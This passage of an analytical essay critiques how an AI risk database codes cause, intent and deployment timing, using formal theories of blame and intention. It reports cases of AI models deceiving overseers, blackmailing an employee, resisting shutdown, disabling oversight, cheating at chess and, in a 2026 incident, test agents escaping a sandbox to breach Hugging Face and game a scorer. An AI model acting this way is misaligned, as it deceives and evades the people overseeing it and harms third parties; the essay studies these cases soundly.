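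Formal theories of causation don't settle which cause is the main one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a definition that starts from a test: an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken either way, yet Suzy broke it. The definition handles this by holding fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, in which case the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Another condition removes irrelevant details, so dropping a lit cigarette can be a cause of a fire but "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" can't. In the Uber case, several events would probably count as causes, and the definition doesn't rank them.

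An earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern, which the same paper describes, does produce a ranking in some cases. It gives each contributor a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before this contributor could alter the outcome alone. If a motion passes by six votes to five, any of the six could have defeated it, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If it passes by eleven to none, five others would have to switch first, so k is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The measure works well for votes, but in a chain where every link was necessary, k is 0 for every link and they all get the maximum score.

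People choose a cause to suit their purpose. An engineer might pick the disabled brake because she can switch it back on. A regulator might pick the commercial pressure because he can write rules that bind every company. Both choices are reasonable, but a public database has both engineers and regulators among its readers.

### When the wording decides

In the Repository, the choice between "AI" and "human" as the cause usually comes from the grammar of the source, as Slattery and colleagues concede. Their figures for unfair discrimination suggest that this matters a great deal. They describe the subdomain in terms of people, who program the systems, provide the training data and decide how to process it, yet the coders attributed 70% of these risks to AI and only 15% to humans. Unequal performance across groups is similar. Its definition refers to "decisions in AI system design", which people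 make, or nearly always did when the source documents were written, but 56% of its entries are coded "AI" and 25% "human".

The first working version of the codebook would have classified some of these risks differently. It gave "AI is trained with incomplete data" as an example of an external cause, one outside the AI system. When the team replaced "cause" with "actor" and then "entity", the coders began to look for whoever or whatever acts in the description, which is usually the AI when the sentence is about a biased AI.

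Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that the database doesn't separate instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained AI, from terminal ones, such as an AI that causes harm. One may lead to the other. If one author warns about careless training and another about the wrongful arrests that result, the database will list two unconnected risks, probably attributed to different entities.

A manager who filters by the entity code to find what her staff could do about bias might search for human causes and miss most of the relevant entries, even though many risks coded "AI" call for human action. A simple test could measure how much the wording of entries affects their codes: take a hundred entries coded "AI", rewrite each with the developers as the subject, and have a second coder classify them without seeing the originals. If most of the codes changed, the 41% of risks attributed to AI would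 largely reflect how the entries were worded.

### Causes that no one controls

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who worked at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, object more fundamentally to looking for a single culprit. People commonly divide AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They argue that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Policymakers then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment.

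They propose adding a structural perspective, which considers how people's incentives and surroundings shape their decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if that interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as their builders intended.

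AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state that wanted only to defend itself might fear losing its weapons and escalate first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. The Repository's rules would probably code this as "human, intentional, post-deployment", the same as an ordinary fraud. The threat of punishment may deter fraudsters, but it would do little to reassure a government that expects to lose its missiles.

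Structure also influences AI, as in the Uber case. More skilled engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained. International competition is even harder to address, because no authority stands above the competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American defence official, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed, but an adversary could easily reason the same way.

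In such cases, changing one party's behaviour hardly changes the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame makes the point precisely. A person's degree of blame for an outcome is the amount by which a different action would have reduced its probability, with a discount if that action was costly. Suppose three companies are racing to release a powerful model, all three skip their safety tests, and a disaster is certain unless all of them test. Each company has good reason to think there is a 95% chance that at least one of the others will skip. Ignoring costs:

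- one company's blame: 1 − 0.95 = 0.05
- the three added together: 3 × 0.05 = 0.15
- the three as a group: 1 − 0 = 1

The companies could have prevented the disaster as a group, but each bears almost no blame when its choice is judged alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same pattern among fishermen who exhaust a shared stock. They call it "somewhat disconcerting" and leave the question of how to divide a group's blame among its members to further research. A coder who labels the cause of the race "human" isn't wrong, since people made every decision, but the label suggests that some person could have stopped it.

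There are two good objections to treating structure as its own category. Almost every accident has some incentive behind it, so the category could end up including the others. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the category could be limited to risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would then be vague.

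The other objection is that the word "structural" may excuse people. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests much more strongly that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Competition helps to explain why Uber's engineers disabled the brake, but they still disabled it. Both objections count against adding "structural" as another entity code, but they count less against asking, whatever the code, whether a different person in the same position would have done the same.

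### What a coarse label can still do

A label can omit most of the causes and still be useful. A doctor may say that smoking caused a patient's cancer, knowing that genes and luck contributed, because smoking is the part that people can change. On this defence, the entity code only has to indicate where in the chain of causes somebody could intervene.

The defence works well for risks that authors describe consistently. The coders attributed 79% of fraud risks to humans and 90% of false information risks to AI. Efforts to reduce fraud should probably start with the fraudsters and their access to tools, and efforts to reduce false information with the model. The two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticise also help in choosing a remedy. "Misuse" suggests changing a malicious person's motives or access, and "accident" suggests making an engineer more careful or competent.

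The code works less well where authors disagree, as they do on privacy, where they attribute 58% of the risks to AI, 27% to humans and 15% to "other". It also doesn't help much with races, where there may be no single point at which one party could break the causal chain. The label "AI" also doesn't show who should make the change, as with the insurer's chatbot. The code is a reasonable guide to where to look first, as long as nobody treats it as a finding about who is to blame.

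### Four attitudes to a harm

The intent code also simplifies by merging attitudes that most people would want to keep apart. For example, the owner of an AI company might build a data centre that uses so much groundwater for cooling that a neighbouring farmer's well runs dry. The table gives four versions of this case. The last column concerns what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only outcomes that the agent desires, as ends or as means. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) discuss it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

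| Owner's attitude to the dry well | Reason for building there | Repository's first version | Repository's final version | Direct intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it | He hates the farmer | Intentional | Intentional | Yes |
| Accepts it as a means | A farmer without water will sell his land cheaply | Intentional | Intentional | Yes |
| Foresees it as a side effect | Cooling is cheap there, and a survey predicts that the well will run dry | Unintentional | Intentional | No |
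| Doesn't foresee it | Cooling is cheap there, and nobody knows that the well shares the same water | Unintentional | Unintentional | No |

The third row shows what changed when the team rewrote the definitions. The first version listed "side effects" among unintentional risks. The final version considers only whether the outcome was expected. The owner who has read the survey expects the well to run dry, so the outcome counts as intentional even if he regrets it.

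The differences matter because the four owners would respond to different measures. A charge for water might persuade the third to build elsewhere, but the first would probably pay it. The second would lose his reason to build there if the farmer sold anyway, and the fourth may need only the survey.

There is a case for counting foreseen side effects as intentional. The law sometimes does so under the name of indirect intent. Ward and colleagues, following an earlier paper by Ashton, describe this as including the "almost certain side-effects" of what a person directly intends. A company that knows its product will injure people shouldn't escape the label by saying it wanted only the profit. But the Repository's definition uses "expected" rather than "almost certain", and doesn't explain how likely an outcome must be to count.

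This leads to some odd results. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it, and the patient dies. Death was the most likely outcome, so a strict coder would have to call it intentional, although the robot operated to save the patient.

Whether an outcome is expected also depends on how broadly the author describes it. If a self-driving car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, nobody expects a death on a particular trip, but a company that runs ten million trips a year should expect about ten. The same deaths can therefore count as an unintentional risk when an author writes about one crash and an intentional risk when the author writes about the company's annual death toll.

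The fourth row covers both people who couldn't have foreseen the harm and people who should have. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks its author worries most about the second, negligent group, which doesn't fit comfortably under "accident" or "misuse". Scott and Yampolskiy gave negligence a separate code, but the Repository has no code for it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat negligence as a question of blame, not intention. In one of their examples, a lazy doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning about heart conditions, and a patient with a heart condition dies. The doctor believed the drug was safe, so he didn't intend the death. To judge his blame, they would use how likely he would have thought the death was if he had read the warning. "Unintentional" therefore shouldn't be read as "blameless", especially for developers who haven't looked for problems.

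### Whose goal counts

All four owners are people. When an AI system can also pursue goals, there are two possible intentions to record, and they can differ:

- **Designer and system:** Someone trains an AI to deceive customers, and it plans how to deceive them.
- **Designer only:** Someone writes a scoring formula to keep certain applicants out. The formula has no goals.
- **System only:** An AI hides a goal that its designers never wanted it to have.
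- **Neither:** A bug deletes a hospital's records.

For the treacherous turn, the goal that counted was that of the entity named as the cause. But the preprint's own example of an intentional risk is an AI programmed to act deceptively or show bias, where the obvious goal is the programmer's. If a description of that AI emphasised its lies, a coder might record "AI" as the entity and "intentional" because of the programmer. An AI that deceives its own makers would get the same two codes. A safety team would want to keep these cases apart, since the programmed AI calls for action against the programmer, while the other calls for a way to detect hidden goals in a system whose developers are trying to help.

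Recording the designer's intent and the system's intent separately would solve this, but it would require one more column. Coders would also have to decide whether a particular system has intentions at all, which they can avoid under the present code.

### Definitions that apply to machines

Several researchers have tried to define intention without relying on consciousness or feelings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's basic idea is that a person intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Ward and colleagues build on this. Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose nothing by doing something else, provided that the outcome was certain to follow from the other action too. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends the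 growth.

Ward and colleagues apply the idea to a robot that fetches coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delivering the coffee is worth 10 to the robot and the effort of blocking the off switch subtracts 1. Blocking the switch also breaks a vase, which the robot foresees but gives no value to.

- It blocks the switch and delivers the coffee: 10 − 1 = 9
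- It doesn't block the switch, and someone switches it off: 0
- It doesn't block the switch, but is certain to stay on anyway: 10
- It doesn't block the switch, but the vase is certain to break anyway: 0

If the robot were certain to stay on, it would do better by leaving the switch alone (10 against 9), so it intends to stay on. If the vase were certain to break, the robot would have no reason to change its plan (0 against 9), so it doesn't intend to break the vase. The robot doesn't value staying on for its own sake, but staying on is a means to getting the coffee, and the definition counts means as intended. AI safety researchers call this kind of means an instrumental goal.

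The simple test can fail when an agent has more than one reason to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He gains 50 units from each death and loses 200 if he goes to prison. If the chance of prison is 10%, his expected loss is 20. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb, because he would gain 50 − 20 = 30 by killing Sibella. The same is true with the names reversed, so under the simple test he intends neither death. But if both were going to die anyway, the bomb would bring him only the risk of prison. Under the full definition, he intends every outcome in the smallest set that would remove his reason to act if it were going to happen anyway, which here means both deaths.

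An agent's beliefs matter as well as its wishes. Both papers discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't intend to cause it in that way. Similarly, if an AI that secretly plans to seize a power grid first blacks out a city through an ordinary error, the blackout should be coded as "unintentional".

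These definitions are precise, but their results depend on the modeller's choices, such as how finely to divide the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If one variable covers both, that person also intends the death.

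The intentions we attribute to someone also depend on which alternative we compare their action with. In another of their examples, a man can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, but compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to protect his shoes. Similarly, a company that releases a model after a week of testing could truthfully say it intended to provide a useful product if the alternative was no release. If the alternative was another two months of testing, it also intended to save two months.

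Dividing events in this way can make the deaths in an AI takeover count as unintended. Suppose an AI seizes the world's power stations to run more computers, knowing that people will freeze. It intends to control the power stations, but it would do the same if nobody froze, so the deaths are an unintended side effect under the formal definitions. They are intentional under the Repository's definition because the AI expected them. The Repository's broader definition seems better for classifying catastrophic risks, since an AI that is indifferent to human deaths could be as dangerous as one that wants them. The formal definitions are better for predicting what the AI would do if circumstances changed. This AI might leave people alone if it had another source of electricity, while an AI that wanted them dead would not.

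Prediction also makes intention testable. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that earns a point whenever a viewer watches something. Each viewer prefers either comedy or drama, and watches anything that suits their taste or is addictive. A system that learns each viewer's taste and one that always shows addictive content get the same perfect score. A tester could find out what the second is doing by giving it viewers whom addictive content doesn't tempt. If it switched to matching their tastes, it had probably been using addictive content to get people to watch.

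Ward and colleagues show that behaviour of this kind reveals an agent's intentions if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts only to gain utility. Real systems often don't meet these conditions. A recommender that kept showing addictive content to people who ignored it might never have intended to increase watch-time, or it might be bad at adapting.

### Whether current models intend anything

The dispute about real AI systems has centred on *scheming*, which researchers define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, review the evidence up to mid-2025 and argue that it was too weak to support strong claims in either direction.

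In one experiment they review, a model managing a fictional stock portfolio received an insider tip. When it had to report on its trading, it sometimes reasoned that it couldn't admit to using the tip and wrote a misleading explanation. In another, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed him. In others, models losing at chess to a powerful program sometimes altered the board, and models solving mathematics problems sometimes overwrote a command that would shut them down, even after explicit instructions not to.

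There are also general reasons to think scheming is possible, and Summerfield and colleagues accept them. Training often rewards something slightly different from what the developers want. The text that models learn from contains many examples of human scheming. And AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody assigned, such as downloading a software library to finish a programming task.

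Their doubts come from a comparison with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers and others concluded that apes could form sentences. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him. Nim's best-known "sentence", of sixteen signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance, or whether there might be a simpler explanation.

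Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to improve public transport and to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then read that its developers had a different goal, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that the model could, and sometimes would, disable oversight after such an instruction, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had a goal of its own. In an experiment on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, the instructions explicitly required wrong answers to certain questions. A coder would have good reason to attribute the intent to whoever wrote those instructions.

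The models' written reasoning is also contested evidence. The public transport researchers thought their transcripts made it "very clear that models understand that they are scheming". But in another experiment, models that changed their answers because of a hint mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time. If written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer, neither an admission of scheming nor the lack of one is conclusive.

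Blackmail by a model may do an employee the same damage whether the model was imitating a thriller, as the sceptics suggest, or protecting a goal. The explanation still affects what to do next. A model that imitates stories may stop when the setting looks less like a story, whereas one that is protecting a goal may try another method when its developers block the first.

Experiments based on the formal definitions could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model threatened with replacement resorts to blackmail in 40 of 100 runs. Experimenters could repeat the scenario but let the model learn that its replacement has already been cancelled. If blackmail fell to two runs, the model was probably using it to avoid replacement. If it stayed near 40, something else was producing it, perhaps the dramatic email about the affair. The chess result is already some evidence that models cheated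 in order to win, since they cheated especially when researchers told them that they couldn't win by normal play. But the remark could also have worked as a hint to cheat.

Such a test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model has beliefs or feelings, so it avoids much of the loose language that Summerfield and colleagues object to. It also supplies the control condition they want. However, it wouldn't show where the goal came from. A model could purposefully use blackmail to pursue a goal that the experimenters had given it.

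Repeated runs can also show whether failures are systematic or erratic, which is evidence about intent but doesn't settle it. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 20 milligrams. One system always answers 23, and another answers 17 half of the time and 23 the other half. Their average squared error is the same, 9. The first system's error is all bias, a consistent error in one direction, and the second's is all variance, or scatter around the right answer. An agent competently pursuing a harmful goal should produce errors of the first kind, because its actions keep pushing towards the same result. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence for "unintentional", although an agent that schemes incompetently could also fail erratically. Systematic failures are weaker evidence for "intentional", because something without intentions can also make the same error every time, as a badly adjusted kitchen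 scale does.

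## Before or after deployment

Most products have a release date, and a coder can classify timing without judging anyone's motives, but the two frameworks date different events. Yampolskiy asks at which stage a system "can acquire its undesirable properties", while Slattery and colleagues ask at which stage an author presents the risk as occurring. The answers differ whenever a fault stays hidden for a while.

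| Case | When the system became dangerous | When the harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| An AI learns in training to seek control, and seizes ports two years after release | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment |
| A hacker reverses the goal of a cancer-research AI that hospitals already use | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
| A model learns in training to cheat, and breaks into another company's computers during a test | Pre-deployment | Pre-deployment |

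The fourth combination is impossible, because a system can't do harm before release through a property it acquires afterwards. Replacing Yampolskiy's question with the Repository's can therefore move cases from "pre-deployment" to "post-deployment" but never the other way. Suppose 100 released systems harm people, 70 because of faults from training and 30 because somebody changed them later. Then 70 cases count as pre-deployment under Yampolskiy's question and none under the Repository's. The Repository's low share of pre-deployment risks (13%) probably comes partly from its question, although Slattery and colleagues take it as a sign that writers concentrate on deployed systems.

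Neither framework sorts pathways strictly by its own question. Yampolskiy's cell for mistakes after deployment begins with systems that "still contain" undetected bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals. Those flaws were there before release, and he also lists bugs and misaligned goals in the earlier cell. If he applied his question strictly, the later cell would contain little more than systems that keep changing in use until nobody can predict them.

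The Repository has the opposite problem. Its example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability due to coding errors, which it classifies by when the flaw arises rather than when the attack happens. In April 2025 the coders placed 24% of the risks from lack of capability or robustness before deployment, 50% after it and 25% under "other". That subdomain covers both unnoticed design errors and failures in unfamiliar conditions, so some of the spread may depend on which event the source described. The coders were more consistent about risks that need a user, coding none of the entries on fraud or overreliance as pre-deployment.

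It is useful to know both when a fault entered the system and when people are exposed to it. A developer needs the first date to prevent the fault, and a hospital needs the second to protect its patients.

### What counts as deployment

Yampolskiy never defines deployment. He classifies unsafe AI that activists free from a laboratory as "post-deployment", although no customer receives it. This suggests he thinks of deployment as contact with the outside world.

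The Repository defines deployment as use by end users and not only by developers. This definition works well for a product that a company finishes, tests and sells, but less well for the way companies now release AI.

Many releases happen in stages. Suppose a company gives a diagnostic model to ten hospitals in March, to 500 in June and to everyone in September. Doctors at the first ten hospitals are end users, so deployment begins in March, even though the company may not announce a release until September. But if the company pays those doctors to look for faults, they are doing part of the developers' job, and a coder could reasonably date deployment from June.

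Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, makes timing harder to classify because other people can change the model and deploy their own versions. Suppose a company publishes a model in March, a stranger retrains it in May to ignore its safety rules, and he sells the result in June. The retraining is post-deployment for the company's model and pre-deployment for the stranger's version.

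The same thing happens when a company retrains its own product. If it updates a chatbot every week, each week's training falls after one release and before the next. The Repository defines a post-deployment risk as one that occurs after the model "has been trained and deployed", which assumes that training stops before use begins.

A product can also change without any retraining. A year after release, a company might let its chatbot remember past conversations and send emails. If the chatbot then emails one customer's records to another, the harm is post-deployment. But the developers may have tested the chatbot only without memory or email, in which case nobody has checked the combination that customers are using. The post-deployment label doesn't show this, and might lead a safety team to look for the cause in something the customers did.

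### Internal deployment

The Repository's definition is hardest to apply to a model that a company uses but doesn't release. It isn't clear whether "developers" means the people who build the model or everyone at their company. A lawyer at an AI company who drafts contracts with an unreleased model is an end user in the ordinary sense, but if "developers" includes everyone at the company, her use comes before deployment.

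*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. (Casper is also a Repository author.) The paper distinguishes this from development, when people are still building a tool that doesn't yet do useful work. By this definition, the lawyer's model has been deployed.

They give three reasons why internal use can be more dangerous than public use. Companies often remove safeguards for their own staff, and researchers may work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Internal systems can also have access that no customer would get, such as permission to change code or start training runs. Their work also matters more, especially when a model helps design its successor. An employee with the right permissions could cause harm with such a system, on purpose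 or through a careless instruction.

Internal use can also affect people who never interact with the model directly. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that Grok, his company's model, would read every post and watch every video, over 100 million a day, to choose what users see. Those users are end users of the social network, but it is much less clear that they are also end users of Grok.

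Internal deployment also doesn't always have a clear start date. A few engineers might try a model in January, their whole department might use it by March, and by June the company might be unable to ship software without it. Kwon and Casper argue that a model can go from an experiment to something people rely on without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Meanwhile, its developers may retrain it every day and connect it to other systems, so a safety assessment from January may be of little use in judging the model in March.

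Legislators have also had to draw this boundary, and their laws put it at different points. The table follows Kwon and Casper's reading of the laws as of January 2026.

| Source | Event that marks the boundary | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| The Repository | End users, and not only developers, use the system | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | A provider places a system on the market or puts it into service | Probably counts |
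| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A developer makes a model available to a third party | Doesn't count as deployment, but has duties of its own |
| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A developer releases a model or gives access to it outside its own custody | Doesn't count |

In the EU Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", which suggests that internal deployment counts, although nobody has tested this interpretation. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover a company that uses AI to speed up work on its next commercial model.

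The same result follows less directly for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. The Act's scope rule mentions only placing such models on the market, but an explanatory passage counts a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company usually has to connect a model to tools and data before its staff can use it, so most internal use would probably qualify.

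The two state laws, both signed in 2025, define "deploy" narrowly and deal with internal use separately. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review their assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could argue for some time that it was still experimenting.

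The federal bill would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not they had released anything. But its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which gives a company that never planned to release its model little reason to comply.

Older laws may already cover more than their drafters intended. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. A court might still prefer a narrower interpretation.

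A coder's classification of an incident could therefore depend on which of these definitions they borrow. If an unreleased model wiped its own company's payroll records, the EU definition would probably classify the incident as post-deployment, while the federal bill's would classify it as pre-deployment.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been attempting a test of hacking skill and escaped from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

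Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, so the counts may be imprecise.

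A coder who follows OpenAI's description of the event as dangerous actions "that no human directed" would choose "AI" as the entity code. But people also contributed to the event, so a coder looking for the root cause could reasonably choose "human". OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and had set tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced suspicious activity on 27 June to an earlier run of the same test, and the responders on duty advised that nobody needed to stop it.

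The code for intent depends on which document the coder reads. OpenAI calls the actions "unintended" in the technical report, which points to "unintentional". But that word describes what OpenAI wanted, while the Repository defines intent by the goal of the entity that causes the risk. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. On that account, the break-in was an expected step towards passing the test, so the code is "intentional".

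The accounts of the models' motive differ slightly. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models wanted the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. The difference doesn't affect the code, because in both accounts the models entered Hugging Face's systems to get a passing score.

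Two models took part, only one of which appears to have been released. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", then explained on 28 July that it was a prototype the company had never intended to release. The announcement contrasted this model with the other one, GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that Sol was already public. Agents running on Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

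The internal model's case is "pre-deployment" under both meanings of timing. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its infrastructure and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training runs for several new research models, including this one, began in May and June, and the break-in followed in July. OpenAI says only that the training "may have contributed" to what happened later. This caution is sensible because the difficult tasks and the other agents' messages also influenced the model.

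The label is still odd for a model that OpenAI never planned to deploy. It doesn't distinguish a prototype from a product a week from release. Yampolskiy's example of the escaped laboratory AI suggests the opposite code, because these agents also got out of a test and affected the outside world. Under the federal bill's definition, by contrast, the model was never deployed, because it stayed in OpenAI's custody while its agents ran commands on another company's servers.

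GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to code. Its part in the breach was post-deployment if the coder classifies only the model. But according to the technical report, the models in the test lacked the safeguards, standing instructions and automatic reviews of OpenAI's public products. No customer had used Sol in that form, so a coder who classifies the whole system should choose "pre-deployment". A coder who counts Sol as deployed and wants one code for the incident has to choose "other".

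Similar harm can therefore have different timing codes. If a customer had run the same test on the public version of Sol and its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had the same damage to repair, but the code would be "post-deployment". A regulator searching a database for post-deployment break-ins would find the customer's case but might miss OpenAI's.

One code can also cover quite different events. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload created a repository on Hugging Face's site using login details that somebody had exposed on the internet. This was far less serious than the July attack, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected, but both would be coded "pre-deployment".

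The July case also helps explain why incident databases contain so few pre-deployment events. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but outsiders learned of the problem only after it had damaged another company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's computers, there might have been no public report to classify.

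Kwon and Casper had described this weakness six months earlier. Users, journalists and competitors can notice when a public product misbehaves, but they cannot see an internal one. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours. In both states, developers must note whether internal use was involved. These reports could eventually give coders better data on what happens before release, if regulators publish enough of them.

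### Two stages or several

The best argument for dividing the timeline at deployment is that someone has to approve a release and can refuse. OpenAI's technical report describes tests like the one in July as a way to decide which safeguards a model needs before public release. Until then, the company can correct a fault by changing one system. Afterwards, it may have to warn millions of people, and it can't recall any weights it has published.

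Release also changes who can find a fault. Until then, mostly the developer and anyone it invites are looking, but afterwards any customer might come across the fault and any criminal might exploit it. So even a crude before-or-after classification separates risks that call for better testing from many that call for monitoring and a quick response.

This argument is weaker for companies that use their most capable models internally. For them, the important decision may be to let a model change the company's code or connect to its servers, and they can make that decision months before releasing the model, or without releasing it at all. Kwon and Casper also point out that a model used internally for research influences which products exist later.

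Slattery and colleagues concede that their two stages "might be better represented as involving several stages". A quarter of the coded risks, and about half of those involving AI that pursues its own goals, are coded "other" for timing, so two stages fail to cover many of the risks. One alternative is the six stages that Scott and Yampolskiy use, from concept to decommissioning. With these, a coder could record negligence at three stages for the Therac-25 radiation machine, whereas the Repository's coders would have to choose "other".

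Dividing timing into more stages would leave fewer risks in each cell. With six stages and an "other", the Repository would have 3 × 3 × 7 = 63 cells instead of 27, and the 1,390 risks coded in April 2025 would average about 22 per cell instead of 51. Many descriptions would also be too vague to place. For example, an author who writes that "biased systems may reach the market" has put the problem before release, but hasn't said whether it began in the design, the data or the training. Coders can record this risk as pre-deployment now, but with six stages they would have to code it as "other".

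Adding a single stage for internal deployment would require fewer cells (36) and follow the two state laws, but it wouldn't cover the July breach. Under Kwon and Casper's definition, an internally deployed system does useful work for its company. OpenAI was only testing these models, so the breach needs a stage for testing. A new stage also creates a new boundary to argue about, as the word "extensively" in the state laws shows.

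A better compromise would keep the two main codes and let coders add a narrower stage where the source gives one. The May episode and the July attack would both remain "pre-deployment", so older counts would stay comparable, and the July attack would also get the label "testing". Coders would add no stage to the entry about biased systems because it is too vague.

Even with six stages, coders wouldn't know which event to date. The internal model probably developed its dangerous habits in training, but the damage came in testing. A safety team would examine how OpenAI rewards its models if the coder recorded only "training", or how OpenAI isolates them if the coder recorded only "testing". OpenAI has announced changes in both areas.

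## When one cell is not enough

A cell describes one event, but most serious harms, like the breach of Hugging Face, depend on several events. Answering some questions about a risk therefore requires a different tool.

| Question | Tool | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of risk do people write about most? | Causal matrix | How events depend on each other |
| Who could have prevented the harm, and did they foresee it? | Decision tree about responsibility | Timing, and the AI's own goals |
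| Which safeguard would have been enough? | Fault tree | Every disaster except the one at the top of the tree |
| How would a takeover unfold, and would anyone have warning? | Scenario variables | Risks other than takeover |
| What happened in this case, step by step? | Link-by-link coding | Quick totals across many risks |

### A decision tree about responsibility

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms from AI that affect a whole society. It uses up to five yes-or-no questions about who created the technology, whether the creators were a unified group, and what they expected. The first "no" determines the type of harm.

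| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
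| Are they mainly state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

Five yeses lead to Type 6, state weaponization.

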